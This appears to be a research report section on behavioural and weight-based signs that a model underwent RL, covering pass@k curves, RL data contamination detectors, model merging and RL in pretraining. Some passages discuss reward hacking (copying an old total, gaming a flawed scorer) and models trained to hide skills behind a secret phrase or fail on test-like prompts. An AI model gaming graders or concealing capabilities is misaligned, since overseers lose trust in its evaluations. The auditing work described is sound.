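An inspector can often run a model through an ordinary interface, without access to its weights or activations. But several kinds of training can produce the same behaviour, so a behavioural sign of RL is useful only if there is a reason why RL would cause it and the inspector knows how often SFT or distillation causes it too.

### Narrower output

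RL makes rewarded responses more likely at the expense of everything else the model might have written. After many rounds, the model may give much the same answer every time. Entropy measures this for a single token. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

which is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.056 when one of them has a probability of 99%.

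Pass@k shows whether the lost variety included correct answers. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose that, before RL, a model taking a ten-problem test solves six of the problems in 20% of attempts, three in 2% of attempts and one never. After RL, it solves the same six in 80% of attempts and the other four never. With one attempt per problem, RL has raised the score from 12.6% to 48%. With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model scores 89.8% and the RL model 60%. The starting model's score first exceeds the RL model's at 11 attempts.

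RL can lose the three rare successes because they seldom appear in its samples. If the developer samples eight responses per problem, a problem with a 2% success rate produces no correct response in 85% of groups. GRPO gets no training signal from those groups, while updates from easier problems keep changing the model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in released models. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions that SimpleRL-Zoo had trained by RL alone. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at $k=128$. Base models also overtook RL models in programming, where a model is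 unlikely to pass every unit test by luck.

Lower entropy explains only part of the RL model's loss in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point.

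By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well above its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, while RL draws on patterns the base model already has. They tested only one distilled model, but if the result held generally, an inspector could distinguish distillation from RL by checking whether the model's curve crosses its base's.

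NVIDIA's ProRL project gave the best-known reply, that RL expands what a model can solve if training runs long enough. *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on writing formal specifications for programs, reports that the ProRL run expanded the set of solvable problems most where the starting model was weak. *AuXSpec*'s own results also conflict with those of Yue and colleagues. Its 27-billion-parameter RL model beat the SFT checkpoint it started from at every $k$, scoring 96.3% against 85.7% at $k=256$. Of about 300 problems, the RL model solved 33 that the SFT model did not, and missed only one that the SFT model solved.

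Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. If the test had 30 problems, those pass@64 scores correspond to 20 and 19 problems solved, a difference of one problem.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such declines to small samples, which can make the model settle on the wrong approach among several it already had. On this account, ordinary RL can strengthen, preserve or destroy what the base model does, but can't add to it.

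*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the last part. Among problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, the researchers found some that RL made solvable. Part of that gain could be luck. Even without training, a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 77% chance of going unsolved in the first 256 attempts and a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256. A second experiment is harder to attribute to luck. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks, but it could fall when they trained on problems the model solved more often.

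*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. A teacher guides the model on the hardest problems before RL, so the gain at $k=256$ may come from that guidance.

The curves therefore often cross after ordinary RL on mathematics, but an inspector who relied on this sign would miss models like *AuXSpec*'s and could also wrongly flag models trained without RL. In a study of tool-using agents described below, an SFT model solved fewer tasks in 64 attempts than its base did. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distillation with reverse KL, the usual choice for on-policy distillation, raised pass@k less than distillation with forward KL. Neither method used a reward, so the choice of loss alone can make a model's output broader or narrower.

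### Traces of particular training problems

RL may also leave traces of the problems it used. Evidence that a model had practised on a particular set of tool-use tasks would reveal more about agentic training than any general measure of variety. Such traces are fairly easy to find after SFT because it makes the reference solution unusually likely, but RL with a program as scorer never shows the model a reference solution.

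*From Representation to Readout* (2026) shows how faint the trace of GRPO training can be. The researchers included 64 test problems in the GRPO training data of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and held out another 64. Before training, the model solved 14.1% of the first group and 13.2% of the second. Afterwards, it solved 17.0% and 8.8%. The gap widened mostly because the held-out score fell. Detectors based on likelihood had little signal after GRPO and improved far more after SFT.

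Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, look for fixed reasoning instead. Their method, Self-Critique, asks the model for a solution, shows the model that solution and asks for a different one. It records the entropy at every token of both responses and compares the two sequences, $E_1$ and $E_2$:

$$\text{score}=\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}.$$

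The shorter sequence is padded with zeros. If the cosine is 0.9 and the responses have 400 and 500 tokens, the score is 0.72. A high score means that the model took nearly the same path when asked for a different one, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that RL had rewarded that path. Low entropy alone isn't enough to show this, because they found that RL also makes responses less varied on problems it never used.

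The accuracy figures are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a random training problem scores higher than a random problem left out of training, so guessing gives 0.5. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on a Qwen model and 0.64 on a DeepSeek model, while methods based on likelihood mostly stayed near 0.5. Some tests were very small. For each year of the AIME competition, half of the 30 problems went into training, which left 15 on each side. At that size, an AUC of 0.72 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.90.

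Self-Critique did worse when others tested it. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained the same two starting models on the same two kinds of logic puzzle as the original paper, but Self-Critique's average AUC was 0.50 instead of 0.66.

The Min-kNN Distance method needs only text from the model. It samples 32 responses to a problem and measures the edit distance between every pair, meaning the share of characters or tokens that must change to turn one response into the other. It then finds each response's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest of these distances. If 12 of the 32 responses are near-copies with nearest distances of about 0.1, the score is about 0.1, however varied the other 20 are. A low score suggests that the problem was in the RL data.

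The method's AUC averaged 0.70 over eight models, compared with 0.60 for the best alternative. For the four released models, the training problems came from each model's RL data and the comparison problems from competitions and other benchmarks, so the method may partly have detected a difference in difficulty or style. Paraphrasing the training problems lowered the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71. Zhang and colleagues count this as robustness, but a difference in difficulty would also explain it. The four models trained on logic puzzles provide a cleaner test because both groups of puzzles were of the same kind. Their average was only slightly lower, at 0.68, so some of the signal seems real. Running the method on the checkpoint from before RL would show how much of the signal comes from RL training.

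Determining whether RL took place at all is harder, because rigid responses to a problem may show that a model trained on it but not by which method. Min-kNN Distance also works on OpenR1-Distill-7B, which learned by imitating an RL-trained teacher. The method's AUC for the prompts used in that distillation was 0.76, higher than its average on RL models.

RL also makes a model's responses more rigid on problems it was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues counted the three-word fragments of mathematical reasoning that recurred in at least half of a model's responses to the same problem. Between steps 50 and 200 of an RL run, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on other problems.

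Access to the model's internals hasn't made detection reliable so far. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) blanks out the key information in a problem and measures how far the activations shift in each layer, compared with the shifts for similar problems. The AUC was 0.80 on LIMR, 0.63 on Eurus-2 and 0.54 on one of Olmo 3's zero-RL models. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of comparison problems, the method caught 46%, 19% and 4% of the training problems, respectively, so on the Olmo model it did no better than flagging problems at random.

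Each of these tests used only 30 training problems, and the comparison problems all came from AIME 2026. Gwak and colleagues then continued RL on data that included the same 30 training problems, which should have strengthened any trace of training. The AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on Eurus-2 but hardly moved on LIMR (0.80 to 0.81).

An inspector with both checkpoints can control for differences between problems. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) does this by measuring how much the model's reward and behaviour on each problem have changed relative to a reference model.

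Even a genuine AUC of 0.70 is too low for judging single problems. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of comparison problems catches about 18% of training problems. Whole datasets are easier to judge, because with 100 problems on each side the two averages would differ by about five standard errors. Averaging also magnifies any difference in difficulty between the two sets, so the comparison set has to come from the same source as the suspected training set.

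### Habits that earned a reward

A scorer that checks only the final answer rewards every way of reaching it. Suppose the program that grades the invoice task checks only the total. An agent that copies the total from an old invoice gets the same reward as one that counts the crates, and if copying produces the right total more often, RL will train the agent to copy. The same kind of reward could teach a model to reason about how its work will be graded, since working out what the grader checks can increase its reward. The model's written reasoning could also become impossible for people to follow, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the steps are legible.

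RL does strengthen rewarded behaviour in a controlled setting. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used RL to train a puzzle-solving model on data in which 50%, 75% or 90% of the problems suited forward reasoning. The share of forward reasoning in its responses came to match each mix. The model had learned to choose the right method for each puzzle, so that share depended on which puzzles it was given. An inspector who counts behaviours should therefore compare models on identical prompts, because differences between prompts may otherwise look like differences in training.

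Evidence that RL damages the reasoning itself is weaker in ordinary mathematics. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. Both models had solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them and the RL model for 23. These counts don't measure how often either model reached a correct answer by bad reasoning, because a problem counted even if only one of its many solutions was sound.

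RL also made the text more formulaic in the run that Zhang and colleagues analyzed. The repeated fragments included restatements of the problem, stock phrases such as "To solve this problem", and especially standard algebraic steps. That run lasted only 200 training steps, so it is weak evidence of how reasoning text changes over months of RL.

SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs would probably pass on any of these habits, including the agent's shortcut of copying the old total. Related habits have transferred this way. DeepSeek's distilled models stop and backtrack although they had no RL stage, and when a teacher model was told to reason in Spanish, most of its student models switched to Spanish too. Exploiting a scorer would therefore be evidence of RL somewhere in a model's ancestry, possibly only in its teacher. A model may also have learned to reason about tests, grading and cheating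 in pretraining, because people write about them.

The absence of such habits is no better as evidence, because a developer can fix the scorer, penalize illegible text or finish with SFT on clean examples. An inspector could measure the habit directly by giving the model and its starting checkpoint the same tasks, once with a visibly flawed scorer and once with a sound one. If only the later model tries to game the scorer, and only when the scorer is flawed, some stage between the two checkpoints trained it to look for flaws. The inspector would need a third model, trained by SFT on successful transcripts, to tell whether that stage was RL.

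### High scores on agentic tasks

Recovery from errors is a more plausible sign of agentic RL than a high score, because agentic RL lets a model practise in the situations its own mistakes create. With SFT on recorded transcripts, the model learns mainly from situations the recorded agent encountered. If that agent never opened the wrong file, the transcripts contain no example of how to recover from doing so.

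On-policy distillation provides the same practice without a reward, however. Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, prove how far it can go. Let $\varepsilon$ be the KL divergence between student and teacher, added up over a whole task on the student's own attempts. Their success rates $p_{\text{student}}$ and $p_{\text{teacher}}$ then satisfy

$$|p_{\text{student}}-p_{\text{teacher}}|\le\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

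If the teacher succeeds in 95% of attempts and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the student succeeds in at least 85%. So in principle a model can become a highly competent agent with no RL of its own. The guarantee weakens as tasks get longer. An average divergence of 0.0001 per token gives $\varepsilon=0.02$ over 200 tokens but $\varepsilon=1$ over 10,000, which would allow the two success rates to differ by up to 71 percentage points.

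In practice, Qiao and colleagues' distilled agents fell well short of their RL agents. They trained Qwen3-4B on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and simulated scientific tasks (ScienceWorld), with a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Every model in the table had 100 training steps in total, and where there were two stages, the first took 40. The scores are for test tasks from each benchmark's "unseen" set.

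| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| GRPO | 86.6 | 61.2 |
| GRPO in two stages | 76.5 | 59.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 80.3 | 61.9 |
| On-policy distillation, then GRPO | 96.7 | 68.2 |

In ALFWorld, RL raised the score far more than distillation did when the starting model, tasks and number of steps were the same, but an inspector rarely knows all three. A score of 80 could come from a moderate amount of RL, but the table doesn't rule out longer distillation or a better teacher. The two GRPO-only models also differ by 10 points, and the model that began with SFT falls between them. In ScienceWorld, RL alone beat distillation alone by only 6 points.

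Consistency doesn't separate the methods either. On the "seen" ALFWorld tasks, the GRPO agent succeeded in all eight attempts on 71.4% of tasks and the distilled agent on 30.0%. On the 64 "seen" ScienceWorld tasks, the distilled agent succeeded in all eight attempts on one task and the GRPO agent on none.

The table includes no agent trained by SFT alone, but *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a base model, an SFT agent and an RL agent. It extends pass@k to pass@(k,T), where $T$ limits the rounds of interaction. In one category of tasks, the base model did slightly better than the RL agent with one attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the RL agent reached about 81%, the base model 77% and the SFT agent 73%. RL had made the agent less reliable on a single attempt but able to solve more tasks over many attempts, the reverse of what Yue and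 colleagues found in mathematics. The paper interprets this as RL adding new capability, though the base model trailed the RL agent by only about 4 points and led the SFT agent by the same margin. An inspector who looked for signs of agentic RL in single-attempt scores on these tasks would have missed the RL training.

Imitation can also be enough for a respectable score, as it was for Olmo 3's Instruct model, whose function calling hardly improved after SFT.

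Good performance under unfamiliar conditions can't rule out a short SFT run, although many researchers believe that SFT memorizes while RL generalizes. Jin and colleagues tested this belief with a card game in which players combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A Llama model scored 17.5% under the new rules early in SFT, 9.0% at the end of SFT and 15.4% after RL. RL recovered much of the loss, but the early SFT checkpoint still scored higher. A Qwen model's score recovered from 17.1% to 19.7% after RL, a gain that could be chance if the test had only a few hundred hands.

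None of these results shows whether RL agents cope better with tools they have never seen. ALFWorld's "unseen" tasks are of the same six types as its training tasks. An inspector could test this by inventing a tool, describing it in the prompt and making it return errors, then comparing the suspect model with agents trained from the same base by SFT and by on-policy distillation. The same comparison could measure recovery from mistakes if each model started in the middle of a task, just after a wrong action.

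A strong agent whose base model almost never succeeds at the task has probably had some imitation training first, or easier tasks to start on, whether or not RL followed. This is because RL needs some successes to learn from. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts and the developer samples eight attempts per task, only 7.7% of groups contain both a success and a failure. The other groups give GRPO no learning signal when the reward is pass or fail.

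### When a skill doesn't appear

A low score may be due only to poor prompting by the inspector. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and these models often produced unformatted or nonsensical responses, yet they solved hard problems given enough attempts. Part of RL's advantage at $k=1$ may come from teaching the model the expected format. Agents are even more sensitive to such details, since a model that learned one format for tool calls may fail every task that uses another.

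If a model fails all 256 attempts at a task, its success rate on that prompt is below 1.2% with 95% confidence. That limit doesn't apply to a different prompt, a different set of tools or a longer time limit.

Deliberate concealment is harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to use tools well only after a secret phrase, or to fail whenever a prompt looks like a test. Ordinary prompts would then not reveal the skill, however many the inspector tried. An inspector with the weights can try to bring it out by briefly fine-tuning the model on demonstrations of the task, and can fine-tune the declared base the same way for comparison. If the suspect model becomes competent after 50 examples and the base needs 5,000, the suspect model has probably learned something like the task before. It could have learned this through either RL or SFT on recorded transcripts.

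## Skills transferred by task vectors and model merging

A model can act as a capable agent without being trained by RL or distilled from a teacher model. Its developer may have copied the skill from another model by adding and subtracting weights, which requires no training.

### Adding and averaging updates

Write $\theta_0$ for a base model's weights and $\theta_A$ for the weights of a model trained from it. The difference is a task vector,

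$$\tau_A=\theta_A-\theta_0,$$

which a developer can scale and add to another model. Merging adds several task vectors to the base they share:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta_{\mathrm{target}}+\alpha\,\tau_A,\qquad \theta_{\mathrm{merged}}=\theta_0+\sum_i\alpha_i\tau_i.$$

Suppose a base model has two weights, (1.0, 2.0), and separate training runs produce agent A, with weights (1.2, 2.0), and agent B, with weights (0.9, 2.3). The task vectors are (0.2, 0) and (−0.1, 0.3). Adding both to the base gives (1.1, 2.3), and adding their average gives (1.05, 2.15). Averaging halves B's change to the second weight, even though training A left that weight unchanged. A common method called TIES drops the smallest changes and, where the remaining ones disagree in sign, keeps only those with the sign that has the larger total magnitude. Here it would give (1.2, 2.3).

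The models usually have to share a base because unrelated models have their hidden units in different orders, so adding 0.2 to the first weight of an unrelated model could change something that has nothing to do with A's skill. Even with a shared base, the new combination of weights may not work. Researchers usually justify combining them by linear mode connectivity, the observation that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint tend to lie in a single region of low loss, so that mixtures of them also perform well.

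### A reasoning update moved to another model

In *Reasoning Vectors*, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) tried this with reasoning learned by RL. They took two public Qwen2.5 models, one trained by SFT and one by GRPO on the same school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They subtracted the SFT model's weights from the GRPO model's and added the difference to Qwen2.5-Instruct. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the addition.

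| Test | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 45.1 → 47.7 | 55.3 → 58.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 → 57.1 | 76.8 → 79.3 |
| SciQ (science) | 25.6 → 27.1 | 39.6 → 38.1 |
| BigBenchHard (mixed reasoning) | 6.7 → 16.9 | 27.3 → 28.2 |

The paper's headline gains are larger, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K for the smaller model, but in those comparisons only the modified model was told to think step by step. Each result comes from one run, and the paper's tables list the smaller model's starting GSM8K score as both 45.1 and 45.7.

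Subtracting the difference vector from the smaller model lowered its GSM8K score to 33.4. Zbeeb and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector carries reasoning ability. A random vector of the same length might also have lowered the score, but they don't report testing one.

It is also unclear how much of the vector came from RL. If GRPO started from the SFT checkpoint, the difference is the RL update. If both runs started separately from the base,

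$$\theta_{\mathrm{GRPO}}-\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}}=\Delta_{\mathrm{RL}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{SFT}},$$

and since SFT updates tend to be much larger, the vector would mostly be an SFT update with its sign reversed. Different passages of the paper fit each reading.

### Merging agents

In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged three agents that other groups had trained by RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RL had changed 3.2% of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool-use agent and 54.3% in the agent for long documents. Wu and colleagues described these agents as having low update sparsity, but that doesn't fit the coding agent.

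Yuan and colleagues argue that averaging harms RL-trained agents because RL changes only a small share of the weights, often different ones in each agent. When three agents are averaged, a change found in only one of them shrinks to a third of its size, as B's second weight did above, which they call signal dilution. Their method, RAM, averages only the changes to weights that changed in at least two agents. It keeps or slightly enlarges changes found in only one.

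The sets of weights that training changed in each agent overlap about as much as chance would predict. Of the weights that changed in the tool-use agent, 59% also changed in at least one other agent, compared with an expected 56% if the positions were unrelated. The coding agent is the exception, with an overlap of 94% compared with an expected 75%. Rounding could explain the higher overlap, because the few weights that changed in the coding agent are probably small ones.

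The best version of RAM averaged 66.6 over twelve tests of coding, tool use and memory. Using the right specialist for each test would have averaged 64.4, so one merged model did slightly better than three separate ones. Some of the gains come from very few cases. On one tool-use test, the score rose from 58.3 to 70.8, which is probably three more successes out of 24. The scaling factor Yuan and colleagues chose also scored highest on these same tests. Without scaling, the average was 64.8.

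Yuan and colleagues couldn't compare merging with joint RL because none of the three agents' developers had trained a single model on all the tasks. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) makes that comparison on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps. McClendon trained one Qwen3-8B model on easy tasks, one on harder tasks and one on both, using LoRA and about ten rounds of RL. The original model completed 6.6% of the 168 test tasks. The two models trained on one difficulty level, their merges and the jointly trained model all completed between 12% and 16%, with no statistically significant differences among them. With so few successes, a merge could be several percentage points worse than joint training without the difference reaching significance.

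McClendon also found a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10 between the two specialists' updates, well above the value for random LoRA matrices of the same shape. This gives some support for comparing a suspect model with a reference agent. But both specialists used the same apps and the same recipe, so the similarity may come from either.

### Sparse updates that merge badly

In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu and colleagues found that sparse updates make merging hard. They had expected the opposite, because two models that change few weights should rarely interfere. The table shows their results for pairs of models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

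| Pair | Test | Base model | The two models | Average of their weights | Wu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | GSM8K | 86.0 | 87.3 and 90.8 | 82.4 | 86.6 |
| RL | MATH | 71.5 | 72.5 and 80.1 | 63.0 | 70.8 |
| SFT | GSM8K | 86.0 | 86.8 and 86.2 | 94.2 | – |
| SFT | MATH | 71.5 | 71.5 and 45.5 | 71.9 | – |

Averaging the RL models gave a model worse than either of them, while averaging the SFT models clearly improved performance on GSM8K. On MATH, the merged SFT model was no better than the base model. Wu and colleagues report a gain of 13.4 points because they compare it with the mean of the two SFT models' scores. For another pair of SFT models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, every merging method scored 3.7 to 14.4 points below the pair's mean score on MATH.

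RL mainly changed the intermediate layers, by a similar amount at every depth, and barely changed the output matrix, whereas SFT changed that matrix considerably. In both sizes of model, the updates of two RL-trained mathematics models were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer. Training on the same subject was not enough to make the updates similar, which weakens the case for a reference agent.

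Wu and colleagues conclude that each RL run learns its own fragile shortcut, and that averaging two RL models preserves neither shortcut. As evidence, they projected the activations from one layer onto two dimensions. The SFT models and their merge lay along one broad ridge of typical activations, while the merged RL model lay in a less stable region beside a sharp peak. The two dimensions capture about two thirds of the variation, and the plot covers one pair of SFT models and one pair of RL models.

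When two models changed a weight in opposite directions, their remedy keeps the change from the model whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight. It then randomly drops some of the small changes that only one model made and enlarges the rest to compensate. In the table, this recovered most of the loss from averaging, but the merged model still scored slightly below a base model without RL training on MATH.

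*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* starts from the same near-orthogonality but concludes the opposite, that RL updates can be added safely. Its merging experiments again trained DeepSeek's distilled models on one subject each, then added the four updates. The merged RL models kept 94% to 95% of the single-subject models' accuracy, and the merged SFT models kept about 66%. As with the rank-one results, total accuracy overstates how much of the gain from training was kept. The merged RL models kept about 71% of the single-subject models' average gain over the base at 1.5 billion parameters and 51% at 7 billion. The merged SFT models were worse than the base.

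The two studies may disagree partly because they merged different kinds of models. Wu and colleagues mostly combined models that different groups had trained on mathematics, while *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* combined models trained on different subjects with the same recipe. Averaging two orthogonal updates also halves each of them, so it is unsurprising when a merged model performs worse than the better of the two original models.

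A merged model that scores below its base model needs another explanation, and the scoring may be part of it. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 33.9% on MATH, while *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* reports 82% for the same model on MATH500, a subset of MATH. Wu and colleagues also report that DeepCoder solved 57% of MATH but only 5% of the much easier GSM8K. Truncated responses or answers in an unexpected format would produce numbers like these. If so, merging may have changed how the models present their answers as well as how well they reason.

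### Merges in released models

According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), frontier developers often train separate experts by RL and then combine them, but merging the experts' weights often gives weaker results than further training. The paper's method instead trains one model on the experts' recorded attempts.

*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) documents one such release, a 560-billion-parameter model. Its developers found that RL on mixed subjects was inefficient because response lengths differed greatly between subjects. They trained separate experts for science and mathematics, code, and agentic tasks, merged them, and then ran a final stage of general RL. An inspector given only the records of that final stage would miss the agentic RL.

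*Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German firm TNG made DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera without further training, by combining two DeepSeek mixture-of-experts models with 671 billion parameters each. Chimera takes the feed-forward blocks that each process only some of the tokens from the RL-trained R1, and everything else from V3-0324. It scored about as well as R1 while writing 40% fewer tokens. By late May 2025, one hosting service was processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day with it.

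Klagges and colleagues also made many weighted averages of the two models, and none of them was broken, which is good evidence for linear mode connectivity at this scale. Most abilities changed gradually with the mixture, but the use of R1's special end-of-reasoning tag, which V3-0324 doesn't write, changed abruptly. Mixtures with an R1 share of at least 0.504 usually wrote the tag, and those with a smaller share generally did not. A behavioural test could therefore give opposite results for two models with almost the same weights.

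### Transferring the effect of RL by distillation

Direct on-policy distillation, the method of Feng and colleagues described earlier, lies between copying weights and training. It transfers to a larger model only the change that RL made in a small model's token probabilities. Because it copies none of the small model's weights, the two models can differ in size and architecture.

The method also improved Qwen3-4B, which was already better than the small RL-trained model, from 72.5% to 77.6% on AIME 2024. Using a second pair of small models, from a different training pipeline, raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by 10.7 points. Running 1,500 steps of RL on 32 GPUs took about 160 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. Transferring the small model's shift to the larger model took another 4 hours on 8 GPUs, and in most cases the resulting model outperformed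 a larger model trained directly with the same number of RL steps.

The signal is less reliable on text that the small models would rarely write. Training on 2,000-token responses worked better than training on 6,000-token ones, probably because the small models' probabilities become unreliable late in a long response.

The resulting weights will probably look like those from any other on-policy distillation, and no public update will match them. The token probabilities may be more informative. Feng and colleagues took 64 long responses and checked whether the students' likely next tokens were ones that RL had made more probable in the small model. After training, the students had moved in that direction throughout responses of about 16,000 tokens. An inspector could run the same check with any model whose versions from before and after RL are both public. The check still needs a control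 model that had RL of its own on similar problems, because such a model might shift the same way.

### Recovering the ingredients

Lineage tests usually still find the base after a merge, but they don't show which updates a developer added to it. For that, an inspector can subtract the base and look for the combination of known task vectors that best fits the remaining update $\Delta$:

$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N}\Big\|\Delta-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\tau_i\Big\|_2^2.$$

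For the averaged model in the two-weight example, $\Delta$ is (0.05, 0.15), and the solution is half of A plus half of B. Two task vectors can fit any update to only two weights, but a close fit to billions of weights from a handful of candidates would be very hard to explain by chance.

Independent RL updates are nearly orthogonal, which makes a grafted update easier to recognize. If a developer averages $N$ orthogonal updates of equal norm, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt N$ with the result, or 0.58 for three. That is far above the 0.06 to 0.10 that McClendon reports for separate runs on one benchmark. Later training lowers the cosine, to about 0.004 if the developer grafts a single RL update and then applies an SFT update with 250 times its norm. That is still large compared with the cosine between random vectors, but too small to distinguish a graft from separate training on similar tasks.

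A simpler check for shared training is to compare the signs of two runs' weight changes. In the 7-billion-parameter RL pair in the table above, the runs' changes overlapped on 11.5% of the weights, and about half of those weights changed in opposite directions, as one would expect from unrelated updates. For DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, the overlap was 18.5%, but only about a tenth of those weights changed in opposite directions. This suggests that the two runs share some training, perhaps because one started from the other or from an intermediate checkpoint, although Wu and colleagues treat them as independent.

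Chimera would be the easiest merge to identify, because an inspector could compare each of its roughly 92,000 matrices and vectors with its counterparts in R1 and V3-0324 and find exact copies. For other merges, removing a suspected component can confirm its role. When *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* left one subject's update out of a four-way merge, accuracy on that subject fell by 7.1 points on average, while accuracy on the other subjects rose by 0.6.

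These studies all started from known ingredients, so they don't show how often the fit would succeed on an unfamiliar model or lead to the wrong source. The method also needs the ingredient's weights, so if a developer merged in a private agent, the inspector would see only an ordinary-looking update.

Such an update could also make a count of changed weights misleading. Adding the weight changes from all three of Yuan and colleagues' agents to their base would leave only about 26% of the weights unchanged, although RL alone left 46% to 97% unchanged in each agent. In Zhu and colleagues' survey, which used a different tolerance for counting a weight as unchanged, 26% falls between the highest figure for an SFT model and the lowest for an RL model. Averaging can instead hide changes. If only one of three agents moved a weight near 0.02 to the next bf16 value, the average moves it by a third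 of that step, and rounding restores the original.

### Whether a grafted model is RL-trained

TNG could truthfully declare that it had never run RL on Chimera. A declaration limited to the developer's own training runs would miss any skill that came from another developer's weights. To cover such models, the developer would have to list every checkpoint that contributed weights, how each was trained, and every model whose probabilities or text it used for training.

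Whether Chimera is itself RL-trained is harder to settle. It falls outside the narrow definition used here because nobody trained it. But if a developer adds an unscaled RL update to the exact base it came from, the result is identical to the RL-trained model apart from rounding, and it would be odd to call only one of them RL-trained. Judging by the origin of the weights avoids that problem, but it would also count a model whose RL update was scaled down to a hundredth or has no useful effect. An inspector worried about learned goals would care whether the update still changes what the model does, while someone checking a promise about training would care who ran which training runs, so the two could reach different answers about the same file.

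## Wrong bases, later changes to the model and rates of error

Most of the evidence so far depends on subtracting the right starting checkpoint from an unaltered final one. But the declared base may already have been trained with RL, later training may obscure the RL update, and the release format may obscure it further. Liu and colleagues distinguish benign changes to a model, such as ordinary fine-tuning and quantization, from adversarial ones made to evade identification. Tests on ordinary released models measure errors only under benign changes.

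### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

An inspector who subtracts a base model's weights usually assumes that pretraining consisted only of predicting the next token. Since 2025, several groups have run RL on ordinary pretraining text, so this assumption can be wrong even if the developer is honest.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about how a document continues before predicting the next token. A prediction that matched the document earned a reward of 1. They used GRPO for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, so this is RL in the narrow sense, although the correct answers came only from the document itself.

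*RLP*, by Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), uses a reward that doesn't require an exact match. Before predicting token $x_t$ from the preceding text $x_{<t}$, the model writes a short thought $c$, which earns

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log\bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\bar p$ is the prediction, without a thought, of a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights. Suppose a web page reads "17 × 24 = 408". If the averaged model gives 408 a probability of 0.2, and the current model gives it 0.8 after a thought that adds 340 and 68, the thought earns $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

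Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using a billion tokens of general text and rewarding one random position per document. The average score on mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3 to 36.0, whereas ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9. After identical SFT and RLVR, the model trained with rewards scored 42.5 and the one given ordinary pretraining scored 39.9.

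If a developer published the first version as its base model, an inspector who subtracted its weights from the final model's would see only the changes made in later stages. If the only later stage was SFT, the inspector could miss RL used to make the first version and wrongly certify the final model as free of RL.

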